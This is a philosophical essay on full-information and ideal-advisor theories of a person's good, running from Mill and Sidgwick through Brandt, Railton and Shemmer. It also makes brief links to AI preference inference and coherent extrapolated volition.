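# Full-Information and Ideal-Advisor Accounts of a Person's Good, and Their Use in Correcting Biased Choice

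## Why a person's choices may misstate what is good for them

Full-information accounts hold that a person's good depends on what that person wants, but they try to correct for the fact that people often want and choose things out of ignorance. A LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, when it actually holds bleach. Drinking it would satisfy that want but would plainly be bad for them. Philosophers have tried since the nineteenth century to say what should replace the person's actual choice as the guide to their good in such cases. Some economists have adopted their answer to judge what leaves people better off, and some AI researchers hope to use it to work out what people value.

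An onlooker sees only the drinking, but at least three things produced it. The person wanted to quench their thirst, they believed the glass held water, and their way of deciding was to take the nearest thing that seemed likely to give them what they wanted. A change in any of these could have changed the outcome. Someone who was not thirsty would have left the glass alone, someone who knew about the bleach would have poured it away, and a more cautious person with the same thirst and belief might have sniffed an unmarked glass before drinking.

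The same act can also come from different combinations of wants, beliefs and ways of choosing. A person who knew the glass contained bleach and wanted to die would drink it too. So might a person who wanted water and knew about the bleach, but drank under a compulsion they could not resist. To infer what someone wants from a choice, an onlooker therefore needs some view of what that person believed and how they chose.

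In standard philosophical terms, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), an intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. The thirsty person intrinsically desires relief from thirst (or the pleasure of drinking) and instrumentally desires to drink from this glass. They reach the second desire by reasoning that emptying the glass would bring relief. In a rational person, the instrumental desire is stronger the more they want the end and the more useful the means seems. A false belief about the means can therefore produce a strong desire for the wrong thing even when the intrinsic desire is sensible.

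AI researchers who try to recover people's wants from their behavior divide things up more formally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use three terms:

- A reward function, *R*, gives a number to each action in each situation, and stands for what the person values.
- A policy, *π*, lists what the person does in every situation.
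- A planner, *p*, is the rule that turns the reward function into the policy, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

Suppose the glass holds either water or bleach, which look alike, and the person can drink it or leave it alone. Their reward function might assign 1 to drinking water, −1 to drinking bleach and 0 to leaving either one. The policy that earns the most reward is to drink the water and leave the bleach. Because the person can't tell them apart, their actual policy is to drink whichever is in the glass. Their planner is whatever turns this reward function into that policy.

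This scheme has no separate place for beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann put all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias into the planner, and they list false beliefs among the sources of systematic error, along with forgetfulness, limited planning and biases such as loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains). As a result, a careful person with bad information and a careless person with good information can have the same planner if they do the same things. The everyday division into wants, beliefs and a way of deciding distinguishes the two, which matters for correcting their choices because the first person needs better information and the second needs to take more care.

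### The simple desire theory and two ways it fails

The bleach damages the person's well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines as what is non-instrumentally or ultimately good *for* a person. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but it may or may not make the giver better off. Well-being concerns only how well someone's own life goes for them, at a particular time or over their whole life.

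An old view holds that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Economists moved away from it partly because pleasure and pain are hard to measure, especially when weighing one person's against another's, whereas anybody can observe what people choose. If well-being consists in getting what one prefers, and choices reveal preferences, then economists can use choices to measure well-being. John Harsanyi, an economist who worked within this tradition, points out in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that choices reveal preferences only if what people actually choose indicates what they really prefer, and he argues that this is not always so.

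The philosophical counterpart of the economists' view is the simple desire theory. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, formulates it as the claim that something is good for me if and only if I desire it. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, adds that getting what one wants is good in itself, that not getting it is bad in itself, and that most defenders count stronger desires for more. On the standard version, a desire is fulfilled when the thing desired happens, even if the person never hears of it and feels nothing.

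Defenders usually limit the theory to intrinsic desires. Heathwood's example is a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. She has to cancel the trip, the snow falls anyway, and it does her no good. With this limit, the simple theory also implies that drinking the bleach was bad, at least as the case has been described so far. The desire to drink from that particular glass was instrumental, so satisfying it doesn't count, and the drink didn't relieve the thirst.

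A case against the limited theory must involve a desire that rests on a mistake but is still a desire for the thing itself. Heathwood describes a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie for its own sake and does not know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives a case with more at stake, in which a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. Both people may get exactly what they want and be worse off for it.

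Heathwood thinks the simple theory can survive this objection. Eating the pie satisfies one desire but then frustrates many others, such as the desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike, so the theory can count the pie as good in itself and still bad for the man all things considered. This reply seems fair, but it locates the harm in the later frustrations and gives no weight to the man's mistake about what he was about to eat. People who think that mistake matters in its own right will want a different theory.

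A person may also have no desire for something that would be good for them. Sobel imagines that he would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and has no desire to. Eating pineapple might still be good for him, but nobody could discover this from his choices, because he has never had a reason to choose it over anything else. The *Well-Being* entry gives a more serious example, the orphan monk, a young man who began his training at the earliest age and has led a very sheltered life. He can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of what the other two lives would be like. His choice is sincere and may even be right, but it is very weak evidence that the monastery is the best of the three for him.

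False beliefs can add things to the record of a person's choices that should not be there, as with the pie-eater. Missing desires can leave out things that perhaps belong there, as with the monk, and a correction that only deleted mistaken desires would not restore them.

### The proposed repair

The fix is to define a person's good as what they would want if they knew and fully grasped all the relevant facts and reasoned well. This addresses both problems, since the informed pie-eater would presumably lose a desire and the informed pineapple-eater would presumably gain one.

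Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which show in their choices and statements, from their informed preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Where the two differ, the actual preference is mistaken. In his example, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Medication A is the best treatment, but Ron prefers B because he wrongly thinks it is the best. B would be quite ineffective against his type of pneumonia. By Harsanyi's definition, Ron's informed preference is for A, even though he would ask for B if offered both. Harsanyi acknowledges that an informed preference is a theoretical construct, since nobody can observe it in the way that one can observe a choice.

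Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who proposed to settle which of two pleasures is better by asking people acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick gave the first full statement in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), although Heathwood notes that he did not ultimately endorse such a view. John Rawls built on Sidgwick's formula in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection. Richard Brandt, Harsanyi and Peter Railton each worked out a version over the following fifteen years or so. Railton's is the version philosophers now most often discuss in terms of advice, because it concerns what the informed person would want their actual, uninformed self to want. A recent criticism of it is Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, which a journal accepted in 2025.

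The informed person in an account like Railton's is called an ideal advisor, and is easy to confuse with the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer. An ideal advisor is an improved version of a particular person and advises on what is good for that person, whereas Firth's observer is an impartial judge, the same for everybody, whose reactions are supposed to settle what is morally right. Ben-Moshe notes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth's observer knows all the non-ethical facts, and that Firth thought any plausible description of such a being would be partly a description of God.

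### Definition or evidence

People who accept the repair can mean two things by it. Some use informed desire to define a person's good. On this view, drinking bleach is bad for the thirsty person *because* they would not want to drink it if they knew what it was, and there is no further fact that makes it bad for them. Others treat informed desire as evidence of a person's good. On their view, the bleach is bad for some other reason, perhaps the pain and injury it causes, and the informed person's refusal is a good sign that it is bad, much as an experienced electrician's refusal to touch a wire is a good sign that the wire is live.

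Both readings give the same answer about the glass on the table, but they can give different answers in stranger cases. Suppose someone learned every fact about bleach, vividly imagined the effects of drinking it, reasoned without error, and still wanted to drink it for its own sake. If what a person would want under these conditions defines what is good for them, then drinking bleach would be good for this person. If it is evidence of what is good for them, we may conclude that the method gave the wrong answer in this case.

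Sobel takes the first reading to be essential to what he calls subjective accounts of well-being, in which the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" what is good for someone. Harsanyi similarly defines a person's true interests by their informed preferences. The *Well-Being* entry is stricter and lets a desire theory count only desires the person actually has. Giving someone a thing they would want if informed, but do not want now, therefore satisfies none of their desires. If a theory holds that they benefit anyway, the entry treats it as an "objective list theory with a desire-based epistemology", on which some things are good for people independently of their desires, and hypothetical desires help one to find out which. The entry allows that a hypothetical desire might in some way determine what is good, but it classes that as a theory about the nature of value and not as a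 desire theory of well-being, and Sobel's pineapple example is on the border between the two.

Coherent extrapolated volition is the clearest case of using a person's corrected choice as evidence of what is good for them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. In a comment on the LessWrong post, he returns to the example of the thirsty person who mistakes a glass of bleach for water. An AI with an accurate model of this person would correctly predict that they will drink the bleach, yet it seems that the AI should give them water. If one could separate the person's basic values from their beliefs about the world, one could replace those beliefs with the AI's more accurate ones and rerun the decision. The modeled person would then choose the water.

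The two uses have to meet different standards. As crazy88 and the co-author observe, a definition has to give an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case, and one clear counterexample refutes it. A method of finding out what is good for people can be worth having even if it is occasionally wrong. A definition could also be correct even if nobody could ever work out what it implies for a given person, but a method has to be one that somebody can carry out. Yudkowsky stresses in his comment that the procedure must be specific enough for a machine to compute, or at least approximate.

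## What idealization adds: full information and sound reasoning

Anyone who runs such a procedure, or uses it as a definition, has to specify which changes turn the actual self into the idealized self. The phrase "fully informed and reasoning well" does not fully specify them. A person can know that champagne gives them hangovers without remembering how bad the last one felt, and a person who remembers it perfectly may still drink too much when angry. The main accounts differ in how many of these faults they correct, and the later ones mostly correct more.

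### The formulas, from Mill to Smith

Mill's test requires only experience. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he proposes that one pleasure is more desirable than another if "all or almost all who have experience of both give a decided preference" to it, apart from any feeling that they morally ought to. Philosophers call these people competent judges. Sumner (1992) notes in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* that Mill used them for more than ranking higher pleasures above lower ones. Mill thought we can find out even which of two pains is sharper only by consulting "the general suffrage of those who are familiar with both".

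The judges are real people, so anyone can ask them. But their verdict is about what most people prefer, and a woman who has tried both opera and fishing may sensibly prefer fishing even if most judges prefer opera. Sobel applies the test to one person at a time, so that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers the first for its own sake, moral considerations aside, then the first does more for their well-being. This version requires an idealized self because nobody has tried everything.

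In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick explains why knowing the consequences may not be enough. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him. He foresees the ill effects, but they are not "fore-felt", and the thought of them is too weak to change what he wants now. Sidgwick therefore supposes a person with a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what it would be like to get what he wants.

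Sidgwick also recognizes that a man may have chosen badly even if he never regrets his choice, because some choices change what a person wants. He imagines someone who lives until death as "a contented pig" when he might have been something better. This man has no regrets because he has lost the desires that would have produced them. Sidgwick therefore has him compare all his options from his present standpoint, before he chooses. His good on the whole is what he would now want and pursue if he could accurately foresee where each available course would lead, with all the results "adequately realised in imagination".

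Rawls applies this idea to a whole plan of life in *A Theory of Justice*, and he says more about the reasoning. Principles of rational choice first rule out the worse plans. One principle favors a plan that achieves everything another plan would and more. For example, if a traveler can do everything in Paris that they want to do in Rome, and other things too, they should go to Paris. Several plans usually remain, and the person chooses among them using what Rawls calls deliberative rationality. In the passage that crazy88 and the co-author quote, this means careful reflection, in the light of all the relevant facts, on "what it would be like to carry out these plans". Rawls also assumes that the person has no misconceptions about what they really want. This is a strong assumption, since someone can know every fact about careers in law and medicine and still be wrong about which one they care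 about.

Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, adds a condition on the person's state of mind. He says the preferences people show in their behavior can go wrong through false beliefs, careless logic or "strong emotions that at the moment greatly hinder rational choice". He therefore defines a person's true preferences, which he later called informed preferences, as those they would have if they knew every relevant fact, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the frame of mind "most conducive to rational choice". He builds the definition from the person's own preferences because he holds that only these can be the ultimate criterion of what is good for them, a principle he calls preference autonomy.

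Railton's formula requires full information but makes only modest demands on reasoning. His idealized self is "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of "cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality", where a lapse of instrumental rationality is a failure to take the means to his own ends. *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of Railton's essays, quotes his description of how an actual person, A, becomes an idealized self, A+, when given "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full factual information. We can then ask A+ what he would want A to want.

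In Railton's example, as Zhuang retells it, Lonnie feels unwell and wants milk. Clear liquids would help him, and an idealized Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton thinks people sometimes make this correction without idealization. Lonnie may happen to drink clear liquids, feel better, and gradually come to want them whenever he feels unwell.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis's idealization relies almost entirely on imagination. He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance. Someone wondering whether to have children would have to imagine life as a parent as thoroughly as possible, and then notice whether they want to want it. Requiring a desire to desire excludes cravings that a person would rather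 not have, such as an addict's.

Michael Smith questions that last step in *The Moral Problem* (1994). As Sobel reports, Smith argues that there is no good reason for theories that ground reasons in a person's desires to favor these second-order desires over whichever desire is strongest. Smith's own account, which concerns what people have reason to do and not their well-being as such, requires the most idealization. The idealized self has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and its desires form a maximally coherent and unified set. Someone who already wants to help a sick neighbor, a lost tourist and a struggling student might come to want to help people in general, because that one desire makes sense of the others. Reasoning of this kind can produce new intrinsic desires as well as identify better means to old ones. Smith expects that fully rational people would all have the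 same desires about what to do in the same circumstances, a much stronger claim than Railton or Harsanyi needs.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Most of these accounts describe the informed person without explaining how information would change an intrinsic desire. Brandt tries to describe that process in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He calls it cognitive psychotherapy, a misleading name because it involves no therapist. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* quotes the definition: "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way", and at an appropriate time.

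Harsanyi gives an example of the kind of attitude Brandt has in mind. A pupil with good reason to resent a bad teacher may, many years later, also resent someone whose looks or accent resemble the teacher's. Psychologists call this stimulus generalization. Suppose a woman dislikes a new colleague because the colleague's accent reminds her of such a teacher. By Brandt's definition, her dislike is intrinsic if it would persist even when she put out of her mind everything she expects the colleague to do.

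She first needs the relevant information. Brandt limits this to what is available, meaning roughly what the science and public evidence of her time support. It includes the facts that her colleague has treated her well and that an accent has nothing to do with fairness, and probably that her dislike began with the teacher. The information has to affect her desires through its content. Brandt observes that reciting the multiplication table at every thought of a martini might dull the desire for one, but that would not show that the desire was irrational.

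She then brings these facts to mind again and again, in as much detail as she can. Doing so whenever she hears the accent gives the old association a chance to weaken, while thinking of them once on holiday would probably do little. Sennett reports that Brandt rules out the influence of another person's prestige, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in values from outside.

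Brandt would expect the dislike to fade. Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, describes the process as an attempt to modify childhood associations, partly through training in discrimination. Here, the woman learns to tell her colleague apart from her teacher. A dislike that would disappear this way is irrational. Brandt expects the same of desires that rest on false beliefs and those that a culture instills artificially, such as an aversion to low-status jobs. He also expects it of desires that early deprivation has exaggerated, as when someone who went short as a child never feels that they have enough money.

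If the dislike would survive, Brandt calls it rational. He thinks we can criticize an intrinsic desire only by showing that facts and logic would change it, so a desire that survives full exposure to both is not open to criticism. Some desires that people learned very firmly at an early age may resist any amount of reflection, and Brandt accepts the surprising consequence that "these qualify as rational".

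Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. A compulsive eater may know all about the dangers, and an alcoholic may have lost his family and his job, yet no fact may be able to change their desires. These seem to Sennett to be paradigm cases of irrationality. He suggests that one could sort desires into three groups: irrational ones, which the process would alter, rational ones, which it would create or strengthen, and non-rational ones, which it would not affect. The woman's dislike, if she could not get rid of it, would then be non-rational. Harsanyi handles such cases by also requiring that a preference be real. He regards a compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing as spurious, however well informed the person is.

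The process may also remove too much. People probably come to like Christmas carols, and even to love their mothers, partly by association, and Brandt worried that his test would make these feelings irrational as well. Piper objects more generally that the test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism* she also finds an ambiguity that goes back to Mill's judges. It is unclear whether a desire becomes rational by surviving the process or survives because it was already rational. On the first reading, sheer stubbornness can make a desire rational, while on the second, Brandt still has to explain what made it rational.

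Brandt can reply that he is proposing a replacement for the ordinary words "good" and "rational", with the advantage of being testable. A few surprising cases don't refute such a proposal. He can also point out that the alcoholic has other desires that would survive, for his family and his work, and that these may outweigh the craving in determining what would be good for him overall. That seems right about most alcoholics, but it would not help with someone whose craving was stronger than everything else they wanted.

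### Vivid facts and their side effects

Brandt, Railton and Lewis all require the person to do more than know the facts. David Velleman attacks this requirement in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). Different ways of representing the same fact can have different effects on what a person wants. A smoker might learn about the risk of lung cancer from a table of death rates or from a photograph of a diseased lung. Both may be accurate, but the table might leave the desire to smoke unchanged while the photograph removes it. Brandt asks for an ideally vivid representation, but Velleman argues that there may be no single one. Unless one way of representing the risk is the right one, there is no definite answer to what the smoker would want if fully informed.

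Brandt could have the smoker represent the risk in every possible way, but the result might then depend on the proportion of photographs to tables. He could instead call a desire irrational only if it would fade under every accurate representation. This test would settle the case of the woman's dislike of her colleague, if every fair description of the facts would weaken it. It would probably leave smoking undecided, along with many of the other choices on which people most want advice.

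Sennett sees little reason to require vividness, because we don't usually think that someone must picture a fact repeatedly and in detail to appreciate it properly when forming a belief. He finds it arbitrary that Brandt requires vividness and repetition but forbids relaxation. Without vividness, however, full-information accounts again face the problem of the champagne drinker, who knows all the consequences and wants the champagne anyway. They need some way to give tomorrow's headache weight in tonight's choice, and so far their defenders have mostly relied on imagination.

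Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), argues that vividness can also make a person's desires worse. Someone who enjoys eating with friends might stop wanting to if they vividly pictured everyone's digestion. The picture would be accurate, but it seems silly to conclude that the original wish was irrational. In another of his cases, a civil servant refuses bribes but would accept one if he vividly imagined what he could do with the money.

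The bribe example does less damage to a theory of well-being than to a theory of rational action, which was Gibbard's main target. Perhaps the money would make the civil servant's life go better, and the problem is that taking it is corrupt. A defender can also reply that the civil servant has pictured only some of the facts, since full information includes the possible trial, the shame and the people who lose out. But this reply works only if the costs come to mind as forcefully as the benefits, and a new house is much easier to picture than a slight loss of public trust.

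The dinner is a harder case for Brandt. The facts about digestion are true and available, and they would change the desire through their content, so he cannot easily dismiss them as irrelevant. He can predict that the disgust would wear off with repetition. That may be true of most people, and medical students do go on eating lunch together. But this reply makes the rationality of dining with friends depend on how quickly a person gets used to unpleasant images, which seems to have little to do with whether the dinner is good for them.

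Railton has a better answer, because he asks what A+ would want A to want. A+ may be too revolted to eat dinner himself, but he knows that A will be thinking about the conversation, and he can want A to go on enjoying it. This answer assumes that A+ can set his own revulsion aside when he considers A's evening.

### Which faults of reasoning to correct

Some faults of reasoning need correcting on almost any view. Suppose Lonnie knows clear liquids would help, wants above all to get well, and still reaches for the milk out of habit. He is failing by his own standards. So is someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. They would pay a little to swap whichever drink they had for another, so a seller could keep taking their money. Pointing out these mistakes doesn't require telling either person what to value.

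Zhuang describes Railton's standard of rationality as modest in this way, since it requires only that a person pursue their ends efficiently, given their beliefs and desires. The standard explains Lonnie's case well because he already wants to be healthy. Zhuang contrasts him with David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If David is already a music fan, he only needs to hear about the festival. But if he has never listened to music, though he would love it, and wants nothing else that the festival would give him, no reasoning about means will lead him to want to go. A new desire would have to come from vividly imagining the music. So the less Railton asks of reasoning, the more he has to rely on vividness, with the problems that Velleman and Gibbard raise.

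Stronger demands on reasoning may require something the person does not already accept. Sidgwick calls an equal regard for all the moments of one's conscious experience "an essential characteristic of rational conduct". Suppose a man cares far more about this year than about his old age, though he can imagine his old age perfectly well. He has made no mistake about the facts or about the means to his ends. An idealization that made him care equally about both would give him a new priority. Sidgwick may be right that he ought to have it, but showing this takes an argument that does not rest only on what the man already wants.

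Smith's demand for unity needs a similar defense. Someone may love chess, their sister and a particular stretch of coast without any general desire that ties these together. A more unified set of desires might be easier to act on, but it isn't obvious that it would be more rational or that the person would be better off with it.

Harsanyi and Brandt differ over calm, though it seems a more innocent requirement, since almost everyone has made a bad choice in anger. Harsanyi puts the person in whatever state of mind is most conducive to rational choice, while Brandt treats artificially induced relaxation as an outside influence on what people want. The evidence from therapy doesn't settle which of them is right. Sennett notes that some methods of changing people's desires combine the facts with relaxation or hypnosis, on the hypothesis that a relaxed person takes them in more readily. If so,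 it may be impossible to tell how much of the change is due to the facts.

Comfort and clear thinking can also conflict. Harsanyi retells a story about Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last, very painful illness because he would rather "think in torment than not to be able to think clearly". Anger sometimes helps a person judge a situation. A woman deciding whether to leave a cruel husband may see his cruelty better while she is angry than after she has calmed down and begun to make excuses for him. Anyone who builds calm into the idealization therefore has to say which feelings distort a choice and which help a person see what is at stake.

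Empathy is harder still to justify as a part of sound reasoning. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare tried to derive something like it from information alone. He argued that nobody fully knows what another person's suffering is like unless they want, as strongly as that person does, not to suffer that way themselves if they were in that person's position. Even if he is right, this desire is about what happens to oneself. A torturer could have it and still use an excellent understanding of pain to hurt people more effectively. To change what the torturer wants for other people, the idealization would have to include sympathy, which would mean assuming from the start that an ideally rational person cares about others.

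Harsanyi allows in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* that a person's true preferences may well include sadism, envy, resentment and malice, since he does not build sympathy into the idealized self. He excludes these preferences only later, when he combines everyone's preferences to decide what would be best for society. His reason is openly moral: no amount of goodwill toward one person can oblige anybody to help them hurt someone else out of malice. The exclusion does not change his definition of what is good for the sadist.

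## From what the advisor wants to what is good for the person

Even if a person's idealized self knows every relevant fact and reasons without mistakes, a full-information account still has to specify which of that self's desires determine what is good for the actual self. The simplest answer, which Sidgwick and Brandt both gave, is that a person's good is whatever their idealized self would want for itself. This answer is wrong in some ordinary cases.

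### The moviegoer and the conditional fallacy

crazy88 and the co-author imagine someone who wants to go to a movie and doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the session times would be good for this person. Their fully informed self already knows all the session times and has no desire to look them up, so the simplest answer implies that doing so would be no good to the moviegoer either.

A defender might say that looking up the times is only a means. The informed self may still want to see the movie, and the theory can then count whatever gets the actual self to the cinema as instrumentally good. This reply works for the moviegoer, but the same problem affects things that are good in themselves. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, points out that gaining knowledge can be intrinsically good for a person, although a fully informed self would never want more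 of it. The idealized self may also want things that are useless to the actual self. In an example Sobel takes from the philosopher James Griffin, the informed self has a refined palate and prizes expensive, complex wines. If these taste just like cheap ones to the actual self, they are not much better for that person.

Robert Shope named the general error the conditional fallacy in a 1978 article. Many philosophical definitions say that a thing has some property if and only if it would behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Such a definition fails when bringing about the conditions would change whether the thing has the property. For example, if we defined a dark room as one that would look dark to somebody who switched on the lamp, no room with a working lamp would count as dark. The simplest full-information account fails in the same way, because removing a person's ignorance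 also removes some of the needs the account is supposed to identify. Sobel writes that idealization turns us into "such different creatures" that it would be surprising if the same things were good for our actual and idealized selves.

### Railton's repair

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this mistake by counting only what A's informed self, A+, would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, and not what A+ wants for himself. For example, A+ has no use for more information, but he may well want himself to want it if he were put back in A's place.

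Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, who is miserable in a foreign country, wants to settle his stomach, and craves milk because it is familiar. His informed self, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is not only homesick but dehydrated, which travelers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluid would soon make him feel better, and would even help with the homesickness. Knowing this, and how distasteful Lonnie would find the fluid, Lonnie-Plus would want himself, in Lonnie's place, to want clear liquids, or at least to act in a way that would satisfy such a want. What he would want depends on Lonnie's stomach and tastes, so if Lonnie couldn't keep clear liquids down, Lonnie-Plus would want something else for him.

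Another traveler, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Railton says this is because Tad's wants better reflected his interests, and this explanation works even if Tad knew nothing about dehydration and was just lucky.

In Railton's view, the facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make clear liquids good for him. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them, but that wish is not what makes them good. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a person who knows all the relevant physics and judges that a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The judgment is correct because of the physics, and it does not make the chance one in five. Sobel takes this to mean that Railton's account only tracks a person's good. If so, Railton is closer than his formula suggests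 to those who treat informed desire as evidence of what is good for a person.

Railton also admits that the evidence may be distorted. Giving someone all the information he needs to act as the advisor may change his psychology, so that A+ can't entirely set aside his present desires when he imagines being A. Railton calls this a measurement problem, and notes that even asking people what they prefer tends to affect the preferences they express.

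Sobel finds a separate flaw in the wording of Railton's formula: A+ might want A to want one thing only because wanting it would lead A to another. Suppose a lonely man never makes friends when he sets out to, but would make some if he practiced hard for a chess tournament. His informed self might want him to want to win the tournament. Railton's formula would then count winning as good for him, when the benefit is the friends. Sobel suggests it might be better to ask what kind of life A+ wants A to have.

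### Copying the idealized self or taking its advice

Michael Smith made a similar repair to theories of what people have reason to do. Philosophers distinguish the example model, on which a person has reason to do what their idealized self would do in their situation, from the advice model, on which they have reason to do what that self would want them to do in it. Overton (1996), reviewing one of Smith's articles, explains why Smith prefers the advice model. My idealized self stays calm in situations that make me tense, so I may be incapable of doing what he would do, and it would be foolish to try.

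*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) retells a case that Smith adapts from the philosopher Gary Watson. A woman who has lost badly at squash feels humiliated and is so angry that she wants to hit her opponent with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake her opponent's hand, so the example model implies that she should do the same. But if she goes near her opponent, she won't be able to stop herself from hitting her. A rational advisor who knew this would want her to leave the court and calm down, which seems to be what she has reason to do. Her rational self has no need to calm down, just as the informed self has no need to look up session times.

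Adding the player's uncontrollable anger to the circumstances her rational self faces would not make the example model work. Those circumstances would then include her failure to reason well, and Tubert points out that nobody who reasons well can be in them. The advice model avoids this contradiction because the person who reasons well and the person who has to act are in different situations.

### When the advisor cares about other people

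Defining a person's good by the advisor's advice keeps the needs of the two selves apart, but it does not separate the actual self's good from everything else the advisor cares about. Suppose a woman sees a neighbor's child trapped in a burning house. Her fully informed self knows that she could save the child and would die doing it, and wants her to want to go in anyway. By Railton's formula, going in would be good for her. It might be admirable, and what she has most reason to do, but we call it a sacrifice because it is terrible *for her*. If everything an advisor wants for a person counts as that person's good, nobody can sacrifice their own good by doing what their advisor recommends.

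The theory therefore has to count only the advisor's self-regarding wishes, and it is hard to say which those are. Counting only desires about the person's own life does not solve the problem. The woman may want to be the one who saves the child, which is a desire about her own life. A father's desire that his daughter recover from an illness is about someone else's life, but her recovery would probably make his own life go better too.

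Asking instead what the advisor would want if they cared only about the actual self makes the theory circular. To care about someone in this way is to want what is good for them, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer raises this problem about any requirement that the advisor be benevolent.

Sobel accepts that people's moral concerns do not perfectly match their well-being. He considers various ways of filtering those concerns out of an account of well-being, and concludes that any of them would show that well-being is the wrong thing for morality to weigh. He would instead let people decide, when informed, where to direct the weight they get in moral decisions. The woman's informed wish to save the child would then count in full when others decide how to treat her. This may be a good principle for ethics, but it does not tell us what is good for her.

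### What an advisor could reasonably want

An advisor who cared about nobody else would still need some standard for turning their own wishes into wishes that suit the actual self. Shemmer imagines an advisor who wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self. We would think that this advisor perversely wanted his actual self to suffer, not that hard work was good for him. People who trust the advisor assume some goodwill, which full information and skill in choosing means to an end don't guarantee.

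Since requiring goodwill would be circular, Shemmer proposes three other constraints. The advisor must have good reason to want the actual self to have the desire in question. The advice must respect the actual self's autonomy, at least to the extent that someone the actual self reasonably trusts could see why it is justified. And the procedure must give a determinate answer, because the theory has no other account of the person's good.

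Shemmer then applies four readings of Railton's formula to the case of a man about to drink from a glass he thinks holds gin. It holds bitter lemonade, which he dislikes.

1. The advisor wants him to stop wanting the drink now. But nothing that he knows or cares about has changed, so the desire would vanish for no reason he could understand. Shemmer thinks it would be crazy to wish this on someone except to prevent something much worse.
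2. The advisor imagines that he has all of the advisor's information, and wants him not to want the drink under that condition. The change of desire now makes sense, but the man has become identical to his idealized self, and the difference between their needs is lost again.
3. The advisor imagines that he knows what the advisor wants him to want. He could then lose the desire because he trusts the advisor, but this reading sets no standard for what the advisor may want.
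4. The advisor again imagines that he knows this, but may only want him to have desires that it would be rational for him to adopt on learning of it. There must be a justification that he, or someone he could reasonably trust, would be able to understand.

Shemmer thinks only the fourth reading is coherent. It gives the right answer if the glass holds petrol, because someone could show the man the evidence and he already wants to stay alive. It should also work for Lonnie, who wants to get well and could learn about dehydration from a doctor.

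The inference from what the advisor wants to what is good for the person fails when the advisor's wish rests on an experience the person has not had. Suppose a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his advisor has tried vanilla and prefers it. Tasting vanilla caused the advisor's preference but did not justify it, and nothing connects vanilla to anything the man already wants. Shemmer thinks it would be circular to appeal to the man's desire for pleasure, because a desire theory is supposed to explain what pleasure is. Even if the advisor reports that a mango gives exactly the delight the man once got from ice cream, nobody can check that the two experiences match. The advisor's tastes may also change with each new experience, and advice based on them would change too. The advisor can only recommend ways of achieving goals that the man has or should have, using information that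 other people could verify.

In Shemmer's last test case, a man in the mood for an action movie goes to the latest Bond film. It is a good action movie, but watching it makes him want something subtler, and he has a terrible time. His advisor knows that seeing a good drama would have been much better for him. But no information he could have had beforehand would have given him a reason to change his mind, so the drama doesn't count as better for him on the fourth reading. Shemmer concludes that we have to give up either the theory or our intuitions about cases like this.

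If he is right, full-information accounts lose much of their appeal. They could still correct the desires of someone who mistakes bleach for water, but they could not supply the desire for pineapple that Sobel would have if he had tasted it. But the argument assumes that the actual self must have reason to accept the advisor's wish. It is weaker if we ask, as Sobel does, what life the advisor wants the person to have. An advisor can want the man to spend his evening at the drama without wanting his desires to change inexplicably, much as a mother can hope that her son will come to love swimming without having an argument that would persuade him.

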